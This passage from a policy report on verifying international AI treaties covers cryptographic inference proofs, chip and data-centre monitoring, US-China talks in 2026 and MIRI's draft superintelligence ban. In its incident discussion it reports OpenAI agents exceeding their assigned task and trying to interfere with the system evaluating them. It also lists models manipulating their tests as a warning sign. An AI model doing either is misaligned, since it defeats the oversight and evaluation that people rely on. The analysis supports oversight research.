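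Cryptography could avoid that exposure. In early November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with outside researchers. With FlashProve, a model's provider first publishes a commitment, which is a mathematical fingerprint of the weights. For each reply, the provider can then produce a proof that the model with those weights generated it. Anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

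Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports how FlashProve performed when researchers tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion weights. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of text, each about a word or less) takes up nearly 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds.

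Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. No company would do that for every reply. But an operator could be required to commit to all its replies, and an inspector could then demand proof of one in a thousand. At 72 times the normal chip time, those proofs would add about 7% to the operator's computing, which a treaty could plausibly require.

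The version of the model that FlashProve can check also differs from most commercial systems in using whole-number arithmetic rather than decimals. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that the researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version with the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every position. An operator would have to switch to the whole-number version or accept a looser check. Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its own products.

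Anthropic has treaties or something like them in mind as a use for proofs of which model wrote a given reply. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) quotes the company as saying that such proofs could help in "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". They would only partly support a claim that a data centre runs only approved models, because they can't show that nearby chips weren't training something else.

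Some in China are also interested in this approach. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong wants Chinese, American and other scientists to work out how to run independent checks without exposing weights or trade secrets.

### Evidence from chips and data centres

Infrastructure-based methods collect evidence from the hardware. Some recent AI chips have a protected mode in which they run only approved code and use a secret key inside the chip to sign a statement of what they ran. Free Times describes a company, Lucid Computing, that is building software that would use this mode to report whether a chip is running a particular model or training one, giving outsiders only a yes or no.

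A chip's response time could also help prove where it is. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server within four milliseconds must be within 600 km of it. Servers around the world could narrow the area further while revealing only a rough location.

All this depends on the key staying secret. A state that extracted it could forge the chip's reports, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. The cryptography can also become outdated. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight large technology companies want to move quickly to methods that could withstand quantum computers. Treaty chips that relied on older methods might need updates or replacement.

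Separate devices might be easier to trust, because both sides could examine them. A network tap reads the data that passes between chips, and a power meter records how much power they use. The tap has access to a great deal of information, so it needs strict limits on what it passes on. The meter reveals much less, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to tell training from permitted work using power readings alone if the operator were trying to disguise the training.

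A more ambitious proposal is a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip. It could save copies of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips that chip can exchange data with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions of such devices require redesigned hardware around the chip.

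A cheaper option is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The group could still serve customers, because a written answer is only a few kilobytes. The slow link would hinder large-scale training, which requires groups to keep exchanging model updates that can each be hundreds of gigabytes for a model with 400 billion weights. Developers can compress these updates, so the limit would need regular review. The limit would require only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

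Each side may suspect that verification equipment made by the other has hidden functions. Nvidia got into trouble in China when American lawmakers suggested in 2025 that AI chips should allow tracking and remote shutdown. Free Times reports that China remains sceptical of Western verification technology.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, which draw on a review of earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

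| Layer | What it provides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Distrust of suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | A copy of the data passing between chips, for confidential checks | Both sides must vet the devices |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with the declared total | Needs separate trusted computers to re-run declared work |
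| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff, in confidence | Accomplices may stay loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check it |

RAND's researchers argue that each of the six layers, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Having six helps because a cheat who defeats one probably hasn't defeated the rest. Free Times is therefore wrong to say that the researchers consider at least six layers necessary.

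For now this is mostly a plan. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they also say that states could probably get round the first three layers until research advances substantially. The other three could start with little preparation, but their effectiveness is the hardest to judge. A treaty that began next year would therefore depend far more on people and spying than on chip technology.

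### A data centre that both sides trust

The Oxford report proposes a way to check members' computing without revealing secrets to rivals. Members would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres. They would also build a separate data centre, which all of them had inspected and could trust, to run confidential checks.

In a check on a training run, the hardware in a Chinese data centre might record some of what the chips are doing and seal the records. An inspector would choose a few at random, and these would go in encrypted form to the trusted data centre, along with the code and data needed to repeat the work. Its computers would repeat the work and report whether the result matches. The Americans would learn only that answer, and the computers would erase the rest.

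Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Each side has to believe that the trusted chips contain no backdoors. One option is to scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this among the open research problems. Both sides would also have to guard the building against each other. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that workshop participants saw transferring confidential information into such a facility as a key challenge.

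Harack and colleagues nevertheless expect that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their summary rates such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of work. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers can train large models across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, and a treaty would have to cover even secret government uses of AI. A modest treaty might therefore not need the whole scheme. But five years is a long time in AI development, and no one has begun the work.

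Research is growing, but the workshop's report describes a tiny field short of money and talent. In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers attended another meeting, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), to discuss cryptographic proofs, re-running computations, sensors and other methods.

Verification would cost far less if devices could be fitted onto existing chips than if the chips had to be replaced, though states would still have to pay for the trusted data centre, the sensors and the people to install them. Registration is cheap by comparison. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* guesses that registering and inspecting chip factories, buyers and data centres would raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, though its author says he doesn't know.

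### Inspectors in place of technology

Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI risk, thinks an emergency could push Trump and Xi into a deal before the tools to verify it exist. "Today we do not have the verification technology", he tells Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*. Scher and Thiergart argue that where this technology is missing, physical access can often take its place. If chips can't report their own location, inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that none leave. If power readings are too ambiguous, temporary access to the code would show inspectors what power readings to expect from normal work.

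A treaty that stops work altogether would be much easier to verify than one that lets data centres carry on with permitted work. Inspectors can tell fairly easily whether a data centre has no power, but to check permitted work they would need to see inside the computing, which governments and companies would resist most. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, draws the same distinction. A pause on training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and better tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

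Even a government that wants no treaty yet has a reason to invest in verification tools, since doing so would make any later deal less burdensome. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly once governments want to.

### What lies outside the inspected buildings

Everything so far assumes that inspectors know where to look. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training or secret data centres and sorts them by the access they need. Some, such as satellite imagery, need little or no cooperation from the suspected state, while others need its permission or rules governing advanced hardware.

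Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. Secret data centres can be hard to spot, and scattered sites can increasingly work together on one model, but the chip supply chain is narrow enough to watch. If inspectors know how many chips left the factory and where each one went, a missing batch is a warning sign even if nobody has found the data centre. However, a register would have to begin with existing chips and rely on their owners to declare them honestly. Any chips a state hid before the first count would go undetected until intelligence services or a whistleblower found them.

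Some AI chips are outside data centres, in devices such as laptops, cars or weapons. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI in weapons only to a limited degree, even after five years of work. Armies don't want inspectors examining their drones, and a mobile device is harder to monitor than a building. Most chips outside data centres matter little for a limit on training, because slow connections make it hard to use them together.

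Research that needs little computing is a more serious gap. A few people with a modest number of chips could find a better training method, and a training run below the threshold might then produce a model the treaty was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which spares small users but leaves such research unchecked. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a state programme. Otherwise a treaty can only lower its threshold as training methods improve, and each reduction brings more chips and more users under inspection.

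### AI systems that refuse to break treaties

If AI systems come to do much of the work of developing AI, states could require them to refuse work that breaks a treaty. An AI agent would then decline a laboratory's request to start an undeclared training run, for example. Scher and Thiergart consider this probably feasible for current systems after a few years of substantial research, but possibly extremely difficult for more capable ones, since it resembles the general problem of making AI do what people intend. Even a perfect version would need the checks it was meant to replace, because other states would have to know that the laboratory was using the treaty-abiding model, that nobody had retrained it and that human engineers weren't doing the forbidden work themselves. The proposal could therefore strengthen a treaty that already has good verification, but it couldn't substitute for that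 verification.

### One inspection under two systems

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to train no model with more than 10^25 FLOP and to declare all large data centres. China declares one with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors count the chips and attach meters to the power supply, and the operator logs what the chips do. After 90 days, the log shows 60 days of permitted work and 30 idle days, but the meters show that the chips were in heavy use for all 90.

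Ten thousand chips can do about 10^25 operations in 30 days, so the gap is just large enough for a violation. Secret military work that the treaty allows, or a broken meter, might also explain it.

If the parties check each other, the meter readings go straight to an American team, which asks China for an explanation and then for access. Chinese escorts take the team to the site, where it tests the meters, recounts the chips and selects logged work to re-run on computers that both sides trust. China says the work done in the missing month was military. The team then needs to find evidence that this work wasn't training, perhaps from the traffic between chips, without learning what the work was. The US government decides for itself whether to believe China. If it accuses China, other governments have to decide which rival to believe without seeing either one's evidence. China may respond by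 demanding access to an equally sensitive American site.

An international inspectorate would receive the readings itself. Its staff would compare them with the chip inventory, ask China for an explanation and send a team to the site if the answer didn't satisfy them. The team would do much the same work there, but it would report to a governing board. The board would hear China's reply before making a finding.

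War on the Rocks proposes something in between, a technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments. It would receive only narrowly specified records and could request access if they were inconsistent. The governments would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach. This would speed up the process, but joint control might let either government block an access request it found awkward.

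| | Parties check each other | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Each government believes its own team; others may believe neither | Both rivals must trust the staff, but a finding carries more weight with others |
| Secrecy | The rival learns whatever slips out | The rival learns less directly, but staff from many countries handle the data |
| Speed | A suspicion can reach the top of government within days; access may stall | Hearings and votes delay a finding, though resident staff could start at once |
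| Cost | Low for two members, high for many | High at the start, lower per member as the treaty grows |

If the United States and China are the only members, direct checks look better for warning of a violation, and an inspectorate looks better if they want other states to act on the result. Neither is fast enough if inspectors compare the log with the meters only once every 90 days. If a secret run took place in the first month, the operator would have had the finished model for 60 days before the inspectors compared the records. Inspectors would need daily meter readings and a treaty right to enter while the chips were still running.

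## A bilateral agreement between the United States and China

The smallest treaty that could cover most frontier AI would have two members, the United States and China. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI and warn each other about incidents, but neither government has accepted a limit on what its companies may build.

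### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials had held talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the talks didn't continue after Biden left office. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations in Geneva, where Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Asia Society thinks both sides relied too much on generalists.

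Interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model publicly. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing the next month to reopen the talks. The first round took place in September as part of the trade negotiations, China's Commerce Ministry announced (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Xi visited the White House the same week, and the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

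Washington and Beijing describe the results of the three summits differently.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" on best practices, to keep AI models away from non-state actors | An "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
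| Shenzhen, November | Humans must take part in any military decision made with AI, and AI must not act autonomously in major military actions | The two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control |

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts side by side. They differ mainly in terminology. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson, quoted in Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, said only that Beijing respected the American wording.

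The difference over Shenzhen matters more. Bessent described the restriction on military AI in a television interview the day after the summit, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports his account alongside one from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi speaks of human control in general. An autonomous weapon that an officer can switch off is arguably under human control, so the Chinese wording might permit what Bessent says the presidents ruled out.

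Even Bessent's version is vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### The November talks and the incident channel

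It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promised exchange to mean the Shenzhen summit. Bessent encouraged that reading in a speech on 10 November. He said the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

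But UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed a separate session for 27 November. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

By mid-November, the two governments had agreed to create an incident channel but had not set it up. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the channel had no start date and that nobody had defined which incidents would justify using it. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't said who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

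Earlier in 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. It is unclear from the September texts whether the United States would have had to warn China about this incident.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It isn't clear what, if anything, they will do about AI there. In Shenzhen they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and the plan could include AI. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue that grew out of the trade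 negotiations could collapse too.

### Why this is not arms control

War on the Rocks (2026) treats the September accord as a set of confidence-building measures. The accord does not restrain either country's AI development and has no verification or enforcement. Either government could ignore an incident or stop attending the talks without breaking a binding rule.

Such measures can still be useful. A hotline gets a warning to the right person quickly, though it can't make that person act on it. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to create permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about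 interference in the American election.

The same article reports that Washington and Beijing came close to war in spring 2026, while American forces were operating against Iran, because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that turned out to be false. If that is right, a quick way for the two countries to check such reports with each other would be worth having. If they were in regular contact, a sudden silence could also serve as a warning.

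But states can drop voluntary measures easily. In 2023 Russia announced that it would no longer share information on its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. An incident channel would also do little about a company training a dangerous model, because the September accord doesn't require either government to know what its companies are training.

### What Washington and Beijing say about slowing down

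Trump ruled out a slowdown after the September summit, telling reporters that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led China by one to two years and that he did not want to open up American AI to a country that was behind.

Bessent similarly argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, as UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports. That week the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres.

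Beijing's position is less clear. Trump says that China wants to stop American progress, but the Chinese accounts of the summits cover misuse and human control, not the pace of development. China's five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. On 4 December a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned American chip controls as a "technological iron curtain" (quoted in Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*). Beijing has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack, which would restrict who gets the finished tools, but Chinese laboratories could keep developing at full speed.

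### Safety work in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would work on AI safety for the sake of its own security, whatever the other did. Officials and researchers from the two countries would tell each other about new threats and compare ways of testing models for dangerous capabilities.

Sheehan, who works at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. China could explain how it runs its compulsory system for registering and testing models.

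Neither country would promise the other any restraint, so there could be no breach, and nobody would inspect anything. Sheehan expects officials to learn from conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk. This is weak evidence. An official who can't explain how his country tests for biological risks probably comes from a country that tests very little, but a well-briefed official may know nothing about what happens in the laboratories. Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials want only to trade safety measures for looser chip controls.

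MacCarthy and Schonander support this approach and would limit the agenda to cyberattacks, unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They would exclude export controls, restrictions on open-source models, and Chinese access to American models.

Parallel work suits measures that each country wants anyway, such as better tests. It can't produce a slowdown, because a country that slows down alone loses ground. What the two sides learn could also make competition worse. Learning that Chinese laboratories test carefully may reassure an American official, but learning that they don't would give the official a new argument for racing. Sheehan concedes that the approach may be insufficient, but he doubts that binding agreements are possible now.

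### Warning signs and agreed brakes

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a binding commitment that takes effect only when danger approaches. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research on its own, models getting better at manipulating their tests, or a jump in a developer's use of computing. If the signs showed a dangerous capability arriving faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would have to slow or stop.

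The warning signs that trigger a pause would have to appear early enough for governments to act. Suppose the governments want to pause before AI does half of a laboratory's research, and AI's share is already 25% and doubling every four months. If evaluators take two months to confirm the figure and diplomats argue about it for two more, the share will have reached 50% by the time the pause begins. The pause would probably have to start automatically, at a threshold well below the dangerous level.

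Wagman thinks evaluators inside the companies, as Dario Amodei proposes, could provide part of the technical infrastructure. She recognises that Beijing couldn't learn from this whether an American laboratory has carried on in secret. A jump in computing is the easiest of her signs for a foreign government to check, because the government can use meters and chip counts. It would have to rely on the company's records, or on people with access to them, to learn how much research is being done by AI.

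Wagman wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences severe enough, that complying is the better choice, though she doesn't expect verification to be perfect. If inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *p*, and the state loses *L* when caught and gains *G* otherwise, it can expect a net loss from cheating when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*. If the gain is nine times the loss, inspectors must catch more than 90% of violations. A leader who believes that winning the race would bring lasting supremacy will consider *G* so large that tariffs or lost chip sales won't deter him. If he believes that nobody could control the winning system, he will consider *G* small or negative, and even mediocre inspections might be enough.

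Wagman's brakes would also affect the two countries unequally. American laboratories are ahead, so their models would probably show the warning signs first. If the rule stopped only those laboratories, Chinese companies could use the pause to catch up. If it stopped both countries, China would have to halt because of an American model, while still behind.

### A verified mutual slowdown

A mutual slowdown would apply from the start, without waiting for a warning sign. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that constrain China's development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He also wants tighter chip controls, to keep the American lead as large as possible. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a much stricter treaty, in which the two countries would lead a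 ban.)

The treaty might limit how fast training compute can grow. At the recent rate of one doubling every six months, the largest training run would become 16 times larger in two years. Under a limit of one doubling a year, it would become four times larger. Each side would declare its chips and large data centres and let the other's inspectors check them. Because the data centres would keep running, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training.

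If one side broke the limit, the other would most likely speed up too. The treaty could keep this response proportionate by letting the other side exceed the limit by the same amount. A single disputed training run would then be less likely to end the agreement.

Beijing would dislike a limit on growth because it would roughly preserve the American lead, and Washington would dislike a fixed ceiling because it would let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited. The negotiators could combine the two, but they would first have to agree on how far ahead the United States is, and neither government has much reason to disclose its best models. Great powers are also unlikely to accept constraints while they are so unsure what AI will be worth militarily, according to War on the Rocks.

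### The case for only two members

A treaty with two members would need no governing board or voting rules, and it would cover the companies that build most of the world's frontier models. If the United States and China agreed on terms, no third government could delay the treaty. For an emergency pause, speed might matter more than anything else.

R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China but sign nothing, partly because other countries could use any limit on American companies to catch up. How fast they could catch up depends largely on chips. Gulf News reports that the latest American export controls have slowed the development of some Chinese models. The same controls should slow a country without China's chip industry even more, unless China sells it Huawei chips. A bilateral treaty would therefore need a shared rule on chip sales to countries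 outside the treaty. Such a rule might delay those countries by several years, but it would also give them a reason to build their own chips, and the two members would eventually have to bring them into the treaty or abandon the limits.

R Street also warns that a party may withdraw or secretly cheat. It cites Japan's withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty, which left the other members with fleets designed around limits that no longer bound Japan. AI developers that kept their chips and staff could probably resume large training runs quickly, so a withdrawal should do less harm than Japan's did.

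R Street cites the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example of secret cheating. The convention that the Soviet Union violated had no inspections, so the example is a much better argument against an unverified promise than against a treaty with inspectors in the data centres. R Street replies that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage and that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from a violation. But training compute is a rough equivalent of tonnage, so the claim is convincing mainly for research that needs few chips.

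Undeclared chips are also a serious problem. In December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he believes smugglers are moving computers with his company's chips. To make a complete declaration, China would have to include hardware it was never supposed to have.

A treaty with only two members would also leave the injured party with few remedies. It could withdraw benefits or stop complying, but no other members could join it in imposing sanctions. The treaty would therefore last only as long as each government preferred it to an open race.

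### Who would carry out the inspections

Neither government has an agency ready to inspect the other's data centres or to receive inspectors in its own. Asia Society finds that in both countries, authority and the expertise to evaluate advanced models mostly belong to different people.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI let it test their models, but participation is voluntary and CAISI can't stop a release. Its standing within the government is also unsettled. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

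The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has worked with the national laboratories since 2024 to assess whether Anthropic's models could help spread nuclear or radiological weapons. The evaluations are top secret, so the agency has experience handling sensitive models. The National Security Agency knows a great deal about cyberattacks, but China would be unlikely to welcome inspections by an American intelligence agency. The State Department's arms control bureau could negotiate a treaty but doesn't test models.

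An executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for judging which models have dangerous cyber capabilities. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, but they can refuse. To let Chinese inspectors into a private data centre, Washington would probably need new legislation requiring the owner to admit them.

China's regulators have more power over companies than American regulators do, but they built their system of compulsory registration and testing largely to control information online. CnAISDA, a newer network of technical institutions, has relevant expertise, but ministries and security services also claim authority over AI.

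In both countries, these bodies mostly test or regulate models. A compute limit would also need people who could count chips, install meters and examine training logs in the other country. Asia Society expects the two governments to spend at least one or two years building something more modest, with contacts between technical experts, political oversight and a few confidence-building measures, starting with cybersecurity and biological misuse.

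## A ban on superintelligence led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, has drafted a treaty that would stop the United States and China from building more capable models, whereas a mutual slowdown would only delay them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the treaty's fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. The two countries would run the treaty, and its limits would eventually apply everywhere.

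MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The case for the treaty requires only a weaker claim, because Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. In that survey, 38% put the chance at 10% or more, while most put it lower.

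The drafters want to stop well short of superintelligence because nobody can predict which training run would produce it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares continuing development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The drafters want every country to stop because, if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only six months. If both countries paused, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

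Article I forbids members from developing superintelligence or letting anyone on their territory develop it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors can't test for that, so Article II also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

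### Two governments in charge

Article III creates an Executive Council whose initial members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus and appoints the head of a Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which coordinates inspections and updates the technical rules. Either government can veto the CTB's decisions. In an emergency, the head of the CTB can change a compute threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Either government could therefore block a tighter limit that the other thought urgent.

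Article XIV also lets the Council amend the treaty. Other members can suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A state that joined would in effect accept whatever the United States and China later agreed.

Scher and colleagues expect some powerful states to bargain for a seat on the Council. But the treaty's fifteen articles don't specify how a state accedes or how many ratifications bring the treaty into force, even though several deadlines depend on that date. Taiwan is a special problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a member state. The drafters suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts IAEA nuclear inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

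The website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has its own draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft uses much of the same wording but replaces the two-member arrangement with an International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten other states elected by the full membership.

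| | MIRI's draft | The book's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | United States and China, by consensus | 15 states, by majority |
| Challenge inspection | Both Council members must agree | A majority of the council must agree |
| Medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | The agency approves; silence for 30 days counts as approval |
| Reports on permitted runs | The CTB passes them to both superpowers | The agency keeps them unless it finds a violation |
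| Amendments | The Council decides | Any member can block them |

The voting rules matter most when one superpower suspects the other. Suppose American satellites find what looks like an undeclared data centre in China. Under the book's draft, eight of the fifteen council members could send inspectors over China's objection. Under MIRI's draft, China could veto the inspection, because nothing in Article X takes away the accused government's vote. China could also veto a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better because it gives the accused state no veto.

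Scher and colleagues chose a small Council so that it could act quickly and because they doubt, probably correctly, that either superpower would accept less control. But this means the treaty's formal procedures are effective against every state except the United States and China, the two that most need monitoring.

### What developers could still train

Article IV bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must use only techniques on an approved list, give the CTB its code and let CTB staff see its data. Inspectors from the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing, so a French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both countries. Runs below 10^22 need no permission.

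Existing models could stay in use, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But no one could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The CTB could exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

These limits would have little effect if anyone could train in secret, so Article V requires every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a monitored site. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

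The number 16 is calculated from the speed of an H100, which can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in an 8-bit format. This format is less precise than the usual 16-bit one but faster. If the chip achieves half that speed in practice, it does 10^15 useful operations a second, and 16 chips do 1.6 × 10^16.

- To reach 10^22 FLOP, they need 10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.
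- To reach 10^24 FLOP, they need a hundred times as long, or about two years.

This assumes that the chips run continuously without failures and work together efficiently. At a more typical rate of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they would need 18 days and five years, respectively. Scher and colleagues call their figures "realistic but optimistic", and a safety limit should err toward overestimating what the chips can do.

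### The limits against the models of 2026

The drafters set the ban slightly below the training compute developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI estimates that about 30 had exceeded 10^25, beginning with GPT-4 in 2023.

If the largest training runs had kept doubling in compute every six months since GPT-4, they would have passed 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, a thousand times the proposed limit. This extrapolation could be wrong by a large factor, but even a tenth of that figure would be a hundred times the limit. The ban would then set the scale of new training back several years, rather than reducing it only slightly as it once would have.

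A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would set capability back less at the end of 2026 than it would have in August 2025, because training methods have improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP training run at the end of 2026 would produce about the same capability as a 4 × 10^24 FLOP run in August 2025, which is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. To keep the original safety margin, negotiators would have to lower the threshold to roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

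Finished models can also do more now, and that is harder to address by changing a number in the treaty. The draft lets data centres keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence themselves. Since then, Anthropic has withheld Claude Mythos from the public because of its hacking skills, and OpenAI's agents went beyond their task in the Hugging Face incident during an evaluation, not a training run. If running a model can be dangerous, inspectors need to know what each data centre is using its models for. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than detecting a new training run, and perhaps impossible.

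Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July 2026. In its abstract, they still judge the plan technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warn that further progress could weaken it. Their judgement that the plan is sufficient is now the most doubtful part of the technical case.

### Finding and gathering the chips

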